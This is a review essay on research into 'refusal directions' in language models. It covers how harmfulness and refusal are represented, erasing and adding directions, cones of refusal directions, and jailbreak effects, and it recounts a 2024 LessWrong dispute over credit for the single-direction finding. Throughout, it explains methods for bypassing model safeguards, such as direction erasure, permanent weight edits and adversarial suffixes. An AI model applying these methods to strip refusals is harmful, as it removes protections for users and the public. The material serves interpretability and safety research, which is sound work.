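Here cos is cosine similarity, and a positive score means the prompt is grouped with the refused harmful instructions. At the last instruction token, the activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful instructions that the models had followed mostly scored positive, and harmless ones they had refused mostly scored negative. At the last added token, the signs reversed and the activations grouped by refusal, though in Llama 2 this appeared only in later layers.

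Dataset style could explain part of the grouping by harmfulness, since the accepted and refused harmful prompts came from similar collections. It is a weaker explanation for the refused harmless prompts, which came from XSTest and grouped with the harmless instructions even though they contain alarming words.

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last added token. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. That angle alone doesn't show that the directions represent different concepts, since Llorente-Saguer's two directions were 73 degrees apart and both separated harmful from harmless prompts.

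Adding either direction could also make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

Refusal rates couldn't separate the directions, so Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction the right answer is "No", which is also a word of refusal. Adding a direction that represents harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should leave it as "No".

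Qwen2 behaved this way. In the reverse test, on harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues report similar results in the other models. This is stronger evidence than the angle between the directions, because the model answered the same question differently depending on which one they changed.

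Later results from this test are mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to Qwen2.5 14B, and 33% of its answers changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, 23% changed at first, but none did in a stricter version of the test that matched vector lengths and included a random direction for comparison. The causal evidence is therefore firmer for Qwen models than for Llama.

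Zhao and colleagues also measured the harmfulness signal on prompts that had jailbroken each model. Among prompts with adversarial suffixes, 91% to 100% still registered as harmful, which confirms in three more models what Zou and colleagues found in Vicuna in 2023. Only 42% to 75% of persuasively rewritten requests did, so some kinds of jailbreak seem to weaken the harmfulness signal itself.

When the researchers fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful instructions, the harmfulness reading hardly changed. They report that the refusal reading also changed little. This is harder to explain, because if that reading determined the reply, it should have dropped as the models stopped refusing. Fine-tuning may instead have changed how the models use it in later computation.

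### How the two directions relate across layers

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They were most similar around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal by layer 27.

The 2024 method chose a direction by how well erasing it stopped refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best layer for erasure in Llama 3 8B and also found layer 12. Erasure may therefore work best around the layer where harm and refusal are hardest to tell apart, in which case the direction could represent both. But the two studies used different versions of Llama 3, so the match could be a coincidence.

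Reblitz-Richardson found that what the refusal direction stands for may depend on the model. Erasing the direction in OLMo-3 7B cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero and left its accuracy on moral judgements at about 0.75. In Llama 3.1 8B, erasing the direction cut this accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Llama's refusal direction therefore seems to carry information that the model also uses to judge right and wrong.

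Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on by copying parts of the activations between matched requests and measuring how much of the effect of copying the full activations each part reproduced. In OLMo-3, a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Sixteen directions related to moral content reproduced only 24% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on moral judgement. In Llama, the corresponding moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals thus seem to depend on a fairly narrow representation of harm, and Llama's on a broader one. But the OLMo test used only 42 pairs of requests, too few to firmly establish the gap between the effects on refusal and moral judgement.

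In later layers, the refusal direction looks more like preparation for particular words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) maps the directions in small Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models to the next words they make more likely, and finds typical refusal openings such as "As", "Regret" and "I".

*SafeDepth* (2026) separates recognising harm from refusing in a different way, by changing whether a model runs a given layer. Harmful intent was already readable at layer 16, with an AUC of 0.946, but running or skipping layer 21 could still determine whether the model refused. Only six combinations of prompt and layer changed from a refusal to a harmful answer, while another 170 remained refusals. Both results fit the sequence that Arditi and Obeso proposed in December 2023, in which a model first computes harmfulness and later layers use it to write the reply.

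### Coupling harm to refusal as a defence

If a model can represent harm without refusing, training might tie the two together. Chua and colleagues first measured both directions in Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of successful jailbreak:

- Prompts that gave the model a persona activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction.
- Reworded requests did the opposite.
- Requests disguised as code suppressed both.

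The model complied with the reworded requests even though the refusal direction was active before the reply began, which is a problem for any simple account in which that direction triggers refusal. Both directions also became strongly active during the model's harmful replies to the persona prompts and the reworded requests. Chua and colleagues think this signal comes too late to change the reply.

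Their defence fine-tunes the model so that a harmful prompt activates both directions. The main part of the training loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities between the activation and each direction, and m is the minimum they should reach. The loss is zero once both similarities reach m. Other terms apply the same rule during the reply, discourage both directions on harmless prompts, and keep the model's harmless replies close to the originals.

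Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. The trained models also refused harmless prompts less often than the original models did. However, the training also directly teaches the models to refuse harmful prompts, so the overall improvement doesn't clearly show that the coupling caused it.

### One direction with a different zero

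Whether refusal needs only one direction is a separate question from what the direction represents. Marshall and colleagues kept a single direction but moved its zero point. If harmless prompts sit at 1 along the refusal direction and harmful prompts at 5, for example, setting a prompt's component along it to 0 overshoots the harmless level.

Marshall and colleagues replace each prompt's own value with a chosen one:

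new value = h + α(H − h)

where h is the average harmless value and H the average harmful one. With α = 0 every prompt moves to 1, and with α = 1 every prompt moves to 5. The method is affine, meaning that it allows a constant (here h) as well as a multiple of the direction.

If this direction carried all the information the model used to decide whether to refuse, the model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often at α = 0 or α = 1. In Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues got nearly complete control only at −0.5 and 1.5, which would be −1 and 7 in the example. They edited every token at one layer, so any remaining difference between the prompts must have passed through other directions. A more sophisticated method of linear erasure didn't improve control and often made it worse.

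The zero point also varies among transformers. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) treat adding and erasing a direction as special cases of rotating an activation. They found that normalised harmful and harmless activations in Qwen2.5 7B pointed opposite ways along the refusal direction. Erasing the direction to zero would then leave a prompt slightly above the usual harmless level.

### Several directions that pass the same tests

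In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for vectors that stopped refusals when erased, caused refusals when added, and had little effect on replies to harmless prompts.

Erasing the optimised directions had fewer side effects than erasing the difference in means. Gemma 2 2B, for example, normally scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA, but scored 47.8 with the difference in means erased and 51.4 with the optimised direction erased. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction, so part of the drop in the 2024 experiments probably came from an imprecise direction.

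The researchers then looked for cones, which are sets of directions that all pass the same tests. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular vectors in which no weight is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of a cone's directions were ineffective as its dimension rose. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones.

Refusal can depend on each of two directions at right angles. Suppose a model refuses when two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 4, and that harmless prompts give (0,0) and harmful ones give (3,3). The model then refuses harmful prompts, but setting either coordinate to zero lowers their sum from 6 to 3 and stops the refusal.

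| Prompt | Intervention | Activation | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | (3,3) | 6 | Refuses |
| Harmful | Erase the first axis | (0,3) | 3 | Complies |
| Harmful | Erase the second axis | (3,0) | 3 | Complies |
| Harmless | Add 5 along the first axis | (5,0) | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmless | Add 5 along the second axis | (0,5) | 5 | Refuses |

Each axis passes both of the tests used in 2024, and so does every direction in the cone between them. The difference in means points along (1,1), the middle of the cone. Erasing a direction can show that it is necessary for refusal, but not that it is the only thing necessary. A cone also doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because in this example a single rule produces one.

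To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues look for directions that are representationally independent, meaning that erasing either one doesn't change how strongly the other appears at any layer. This is stricter than requiring the directions to be at right angles, because erasing one at an early layer can still change what later layers write along the other.

They still found several directions that were independent of the difference in means and of each other. Erasing any one of these produced harmful answers much more often than erasing a random vector, though those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more together was more effective than erasing the difference in means. In the simple example, the only direction independent of the difference in means is (1,−1), and erasing it changes nothing, so the example can't produce this result.

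It is less clear that these extra directions carry a signal about harm. They should be nearly at right angles to the difference in means, because otherwise erasing one would directly remove part of the other. Harmful and harmless prompts have the same average projection onto a vector at right angles to the difference in means, at least at the layer and token where the means were calculated. Erasing the vector there can't remove an average difference, so it must work at other layers or tokens, or by removing something that both kinds of prompt share.

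Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can affect one of these directions. An automated search found suffixes that suppressed it, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as erasing the direction did. However, the search also optimised the suffixes directly for compliance, which could explain their success. The researchers had trained all their directions towards the same example replies, generated using the difference in means. They note that using the same replies may have limited their search for distinct mechanisms.

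### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond a model's abilities, questions that treat the model as human, and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions for unsafe content tended to group together, separately from those for missing abilities or information. Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal directions were fairly similar across categories of harm. The two findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues' categories didn't include other reasons for refusing.

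Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording. For example, the direction from questions that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it isn't human. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act like a single control knob. But at the strengths they tabulate, most directions made the models refuse over 90% of all prompts, including harmless ones, so differences between directions would be hard to see. They report a similar pattern at lower strengths.

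Erasing the directions revealed larger differences. The table shows how many prompts a model correctly refused before the erasure but did not refuse after it.

| Source of the erased direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
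| All 11 categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues also say that erasing a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves other kinds of refusal at about 30% to 50%. This claim is hard to reconcile with the table's low figures for general safety.

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so the result both supports and qualifies the 2024 claim. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and all these parts are equal in length and at right angles to each other. Any two categories' directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Erasing one category's direction from another category's prompt would remove half of the shared part, while erasing the average of all 11 directions would remove all of it. Arditi's group combined three harmful datasets, which may have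 helped in the same way.

Joad and colleagues found further evidence of a shared part by using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. All the categories shared a small set of features, and a larger set appeared in only one or a few categories.

The differences between categories may also explain some of the weak results from 2023. Panickssery's August vector came partly from opinion questions, and subtracting it mostly changed whether Llama 2 denied having preferences. If a vector mainly represents that kind of refusal, it may have little effect on refusals of dangerous requests.

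### Larger and newer models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) includes a comparison with random directions, which many earlier studies lacked. Erasing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. Only the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, became more compliant, and its harmful answers rose from 22% to 45%.

Erasing the difference-in-means direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 51% in Qwen3 4B and from 1% to 65% in Qwen2.5 7B. The most effective method in the comparison erased five directions and reached 96% in Qwen2.5 7B. So a single direction has a large and specific effect in these models, but it doesn't account for every refusal.

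In 2025, Ali and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a refusal vector had less effect in larger Llama 2 models. They suggest that the extra computation in a larger model outweighs the vector's effect. Larger models may also spread refusal over more directions, as the Qwen2.5 cones suggest, so that one vector covers less of it. But Ali and colleagues tested only choices between given answers, and the 2024 experiments used a single direction to stop free-text refusals in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The 2025 result therefore weakens conclusions about steering by addition more than it weakens the single-direction claim.

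The finding also seems to extend beyond transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which carries information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention. A rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into this model, where the direction still controls refusal. Some rotation can always map one direction onto another, so the match is informative only if the researchers fitted the rotation to other activations. The control over refusal is better evidence, and it suggests that not every model without attention produces the nonsense Marshall and colleagues got from a recurrent model.

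Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much individual attention heads contribute to refusal in OLMo-3. The top head supplied 11.7% of the heads' combined contribution, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. This supports the explanation that Arditi and Obeso failed to stop refusals by removing six heads because many components can write to one direction.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, may not settle on a refusal by the end of the prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning that described a benign request as harmful led to a refusal in all 7 cases. Reasoning that described the request as harmless reversed 6 of 10 refusals. The samples are small, but they suggest that directions read from the prompt alone can't fully determine whether these models refuse.

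## Who credited whom, on the forum and in papers

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* was posted on LessWrong on 27 April 2024 with a section headed "Citing this work" but no related-work section. Zou and one of his co-authors on the October 2023 paper soon objected. The argument that followed in the comments was partly about what the earlier paper had shown and partly about what credit a forum post should give to earlier research.

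The co-author was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He posts on LessWrong as "Dan H", and *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies* includes two comments from this thread that open with "From Andy Zou". Hendrycks was passing on Zou's arguments, but he also edited them and added his own remarks, so it isn't always clear which of the two is speaking.

### The complaint and the edits

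In the first comment, Zou wrote that section 6.2 of the October paper, which contains the Vicuna experiments on harmfulness, "shows exactly this". Zou also linked to the demonstration notebook in the paper's code repository. Arditi replied that the paper had inspired his group but that they considered their own work quite distinct. He said they had examined section 6.2 carefully before writing and hadn't found the same result there.

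In the second comment, Hendrycks used that statement against him. Hendrycks called the omission highly unusual because the two works were so similar, and alleged that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments "is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct". He also said that norms for thoroughness are weaker for a blog post. He noted that he had lightly edited this passage for clarity.

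The allegation depends on the word "knowingly". Hendrycks supported it by saying that a supervisor of the new work had discussed the October paper with him months earlier, and that its lead author had discussed the paper with Zou. Arditi did not deny knowing about the paper. He said his group had reviewed section 6.2 to check that their findings were different, and concluded that they were. He said they had always planned a related-work section for the academic paper, called its absence from the post his mistake, and apologised.

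The comments give no good reason to think the authors were hiding the earlier paper. Arditi volunteered that he had studied the relevant section, which would be odd if he had meant to conceal it. But the omission is also harder to excuse because he knew the paper that well, and he didn't try to excuse it.

The authors quickly added a related-work section to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. According to a note in the post, they added it on 28 April, after the discussion in the comments, to separate their own contributions from established knowledge. On 29 April, Arditi edited his reply to list the changes. The authors had also removed "Citing this work", to emphasise that the post was an informal write-up. He still disputed what he called the serious allegation that the two works were the same.

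On 30 April Arditi added that Hendrycks's first comment had not originally ended with the sentence "This should be cited". According to Arditi, Hendrycks added that sentence after the reply, without marking the change, which is why the reply dealt only with duplication. Arditi called the request for a citation "highly reasonable". Another commenter thought the unmarked edit was in bad faith because it made an accusation of duplicate work look like a request for a citation. That commenter had learned of the edit from the post's authors, so the comment doesn't independently confirm Arditi's account.

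A third commenter, who knew all the authors but hadn't worked on the project, tried to defend both sides. The commenter wrote that Hendrycks and Zou had improved the post by asking for related work and deserved acknowledgement instead of downvotes. But the commenter also rejected the claim that section 6.2 showed exactly the same thing, along with the accusations of plagiarism, arguing that changing an experimental setup and scaling it to larger models is valuable original work.

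Hendrycks softened his position in later edits, which appear in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*. At first he asked that the academic version of the post cite the October paper and acknowledge the similarities. He also complained that retaliatory votes had very quickly taken his comment to −18. He then reported that Neel Nanda, one of the post's supervisors, had agreed on X that the October paper was highly relevant and said he would cite it. Hendrycks wrote that "this resolves the situation" if the coverage was fair and reasonable. In a last edit he said he didn't think the missing citation was a big deal, because he regarded LessWrong as a place for rough drafts of research.

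### Whether the earlier paper had shown the same result

Zou's group had added a direction to make Vicuna refuse more often. His main argument was that bypassing refusal is "merely adding a negative sign to the direction", and that either experiment shows that a single direction can mediate refusal, as the new post's title claims.

The experiment with six attention heads in Llama 2 had already shown that strengthening and weakening a signal needn't have equal and opposite effects on refusal. If a model has a second route to refusal, strengthening one signal can cause a refusal even though weakening it doesn't prevent one.

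Zou had an example of the reversed sign in the notebook, but only for one prompt on one model. Arditi said he would be interested in a more thorough demonstration across prompts and models, and in a comparison of the two methods on refusal and coherence.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "mediated". If it means only that changing the direction changes how often a model refuses, then Zou and colleagues had shown it in Vicuna. In causal analysis, however, a mediator is usually something through which a cause produces its effect, so blocking the mediator should reduce the effect. Showing mediation in this sense requires evidence of what happens when the direction is removed. The academic paper's abstract relies on both kinds of evidence.

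Zou also argued that erasing a direction is a special case of what his paper did, since both methods combine the activation with a multiple of the direction. The algebra is correct for a single activation, but erasure needs a different multiple for each activation, while ordinary steering uses the same multiple for all of them. The piece-wise operator changes the multiple's sign, but not its size, according to the projection, so it can't reproduce erasure across a whole prompt either. Hendrycks added that his group had tried erasure and hadn't found it worth the complication, and that he looked forward to any results suggesting a strong improvement.

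Arditi argued that Zou and colleagues' reading vectors represent harmfulness and not refusal, because jailbreaks had stopped Vicuna from refusing without affecting the vectors' accuracy. This argument is weaker than his main one. It does little to distinguish the two studies, because his group used the same kind of contrast and made no claim about what their own direction represents.

He also wrote that the October paper doesn't report bypassing refusal. This is true of section 6.2, but elsewhere the paper reports bypassing refusal with the happiness vector. That result would have helped Zou and Hendrycks only a little, since happiness is a different concept, but it shows that the paper's experiments had changed refusal in both directions.

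### Panickssery's six differences

Panickssery also claimed priority in the thread, writing that, as far as she could tell, her August 2023 post was the earliest work on changing refusal in an RLHF-trained model by adding vectors to the residual stream. She then listed six ways the April post went beyond both her work and Zou and colleagues'. Hendrycks called the list inaccurate and answered each item.

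| Panickssery on the April 2024 post | Hendrycks on the October 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Removes refusal fully, with much less effect on coherence and other abilities than normal steering | The models in the paper and notebook are coherent |
| Investigates erasure thoroughly as an alternative to trying many vector lengths | His group investigated erasure too, without finding a substantial benefit for jailbreaking |
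| Finds that harmful and harmless instructions give the most effective vector, and investigates which token to use | The paper uses harmful and harmless instructions |
| Finds that erasing one direction at all layers improves on steering at a single layer | The paper also targets multiple layers |
| Tests many models | The paper used Vicuna and the notebook Llama 2, and the general approach worked on many models |
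| Describes a way to make the change permanent in the weights | The paper edits weights as well |

Hendrycks was right that the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions wasn't new. Panickssery, however, had claimed that the new work found this contrast to be better than the alternatives. The April post describes only that contrast and doesn't compare it with vectors taken from responses. It does report that the last token of the prompt worked well for most models and that other tokens near the end worked better for some.

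Neither side had much evidence about coherence in April. Panickssery's claim about other abilities went further than the post, which gave sample replies and a safety score but no general benchmarks. One reader said a few examples weren't enough, because it's easy to fool yourself without numbers, and doubted that the October paper had done any better. Arditi agreed that evaluation should be more thorough and said his group planned to include standard benchmarks in their paper.

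A reader measured a perplexity of 9.75 for an ordinary copy of Llama 3 8B and 9.22 for an edited one. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better, but the edit is unlikely to have improved the model. The ordinary copy stored its weights at lower precision, which another reader warned reduces this model's quality by an unusual amount. The test is therefore some evidence that the edit didn't cause severe damage, but it can't measure a small loss.

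"Fully" was also slightly too strong, since another reader noticed that about 2% to 7% of refusals remained after the erasure. Even so, Panickssery's case is strongest on the number of models and the size of the effect. Hendrycks replied that the general approach had worked on many models, but he was referring to other concepts. For refusal and harmfulness, he named only Vicuna and Llama 2, and he gave no figures in the thread for his group's attempts at erasure. His group set the method aside without publishing the result, which takes little credit away from the group that later showed it working across ten models.

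The disagreement about weights came partly from terminology. Panickssery looked through the October paper again and couldn't find an edit of the same type, which changes the weights directly, without training, so that the model can no longer write to a direction. The paper's own method, LoRRA, fine-tunes a model to change its representations. Hendrycks wrote in another comment that he counts both weights and activations as representations, so he considers LoRRA a central example of representation engineering. This difference in method is probably the least important of the six. Arditi described the permanent edit as "just a nice trick", mathematically equivalent to erasing the direction while the model runs, and wasn't sure whether it was new.

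In her last reply, Panickssery accepted that Zou and colleagues had investigated many of these techniques somewhere in their paper, but asked whether they had tried them for removing refusal in particular. She had spent some time on that problem and found that it was easy to reduce or increase refusal, but hard to remove it fully without the right technique and vector. Her results fit this, since subtraction had damaged the text in August 2023 and barely changed free-text refusals in December.

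### What a forum post owes to earlier work

Panickssery agreed that an academic paper on this subject should discuss the October 2023 paper. But she thought people should be free to post research updates on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum without a thorough literature review. Many papers and posts on steering had come out around the same time, including several on bypassing refusal, so a complete review would take a lot of work.

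Hendrycks accepted this as long as people who write such posts don't expect to be cited. He argued that a post with a "Citing this work" section presents itself as an academic publication and should follow academic standards. Otherwise, he said, researchers would do best to post daily notes to claim ideas early, and everyone else would feel pressure to do the same, which he called a race to the bottom.

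He also thought the original post's choice of citations made its progress seem greater than it was. The post cited some earlier research on removing safeguards by fine-tuning and on directions for truth, but not the experiments closest to its own. This is a stronger criticism than the lack of a literature review, because readers who see a few citations may assume they are the most relevant ones and not look elsewhere.

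In an earlier LessWrong discussion, Hendrycks had criticised a post for citing too few papers. A co-author replied that it cited 14, but ambiguous formatting had made it look like two. In the April thread, Hendrycks said that people on LessWrong ganged up on him nearly every time he mentioned academic standards, perhaps because it felt like an outside community imposing its rules. He pointed to his experience reviewing for and organising machine learning conferences.

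The two sides agreed more than the tone of the thread suggests. Both thought the academic paper should cite Zou and colleagues, and neither demanded a full review from an informal post. The authors met Hendrycks's condition by removing "Citing this work", and did more than Panickssery thought necessary by adding the related-work section.

A dated public post can establish priority whether or not it asks for citations, so removing the section on citation doesn't fully address the concern about early claims. Panickssery used her August 2023 post to establish priority, although it was an informal write-up with no refusal rates. Academic papers also cite relevant forum work, and the December 2023 paper on contrastive activation addition cites both Zou and colleagues and her post. A more practical rule would be for authors to name the two or three closest earlier works whenever they present a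 result as new. The April post named considerably more than that within about a day.

### What the edited post credits

The new section in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* credits Zou and colleagues with showing that their harmfulness directions classify instructions accurately even under jailbreaks, and that amplifying harmfulness restores refusals. It says that section 6.2 of their paper "overlaps significantly" with the new results on inducing refusal. It also credits them with arguing that studying a model's representations may be more productive than studying its circuits, and says that the new findings reinforce this argument.

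The section claims one result for the new work, noting that Zou and colleagues "do not report results on bypassing refusal". This describes section 6.2 fairly and matches the distinction Arditi had drawn in the comments. Overall, the section seems to give the fair coverage Hendrycks asked for, although it still takes the authors' side in the disagreement about novelty.

A reader pointed out that the text seemed to list a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues among studies that intervene on a model, although that paper only extracts directions. Arditi thanked the reader and said he would fix it. The current version cites the paper only for extracting a direction that corresponds to a concept.

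The section still leaves out some close precursors. It discusses Panickssery and colleagues' December 2023 paper but not her August post, even though she had brought it up in the same thread. It also omits Wang and Shu's November 2023 paper on steering as an attack. *Refusal mechanisms* is missing too, although the statement of author contributions says that the new work builds on their earlier project. These gaps are small compared with the original one. Two of the three omissions are forum posts, so the section covered papers better than posts, even though it was written during an argument about forum norms.

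Panickssery mentored Arditi and Obeso's December 2023 project. The April post's five authors, Arditi, Obeso, Aaquib Syed, Wes Gurnee and Nanda, thanked her and Daniel Paleka for helpful conversations and review. Panickssery and Paleka are both among the seven authors listed on the version presented at NeurIPS in 2024.

In the April thread, Panickssery said that she wasn't in the research group, which matches the post's list of authors. She mentioned this because she had voted strongly against Hendrycks's comment and didn't want him to mistake her vote for retaliation by the group. She had mentored two of the post's authors and reviewed a draft, so she was not a neutral judge of its novelty. This matters less because most of her six points can be checked against the two texts, and because she also ranked the new post above her own earlier work.

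People still wrongly credit the work with introducing steering vectors, despite the citations in the edited post. The supervisor who reported this mistake also wrote that the paper had more than 400 citations and had inspired at least some research at every frontier lab. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face had names showing that their makers had used an adaptation of the technique. The supervisor added that "we thus accidentally claimed some credit" for the general finding that concepts are often single directions.

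Hendrycks had worried in April 2024 that missing citations would make the post look more original than it was. The supervisor's explanation for the misplaced credit was that many readers hadn't come across the idea before and associated it with the removal of refusal because that demonstration was so striking. If that is right, even complete citations would have corrected the impression only among people who read the related-work section.
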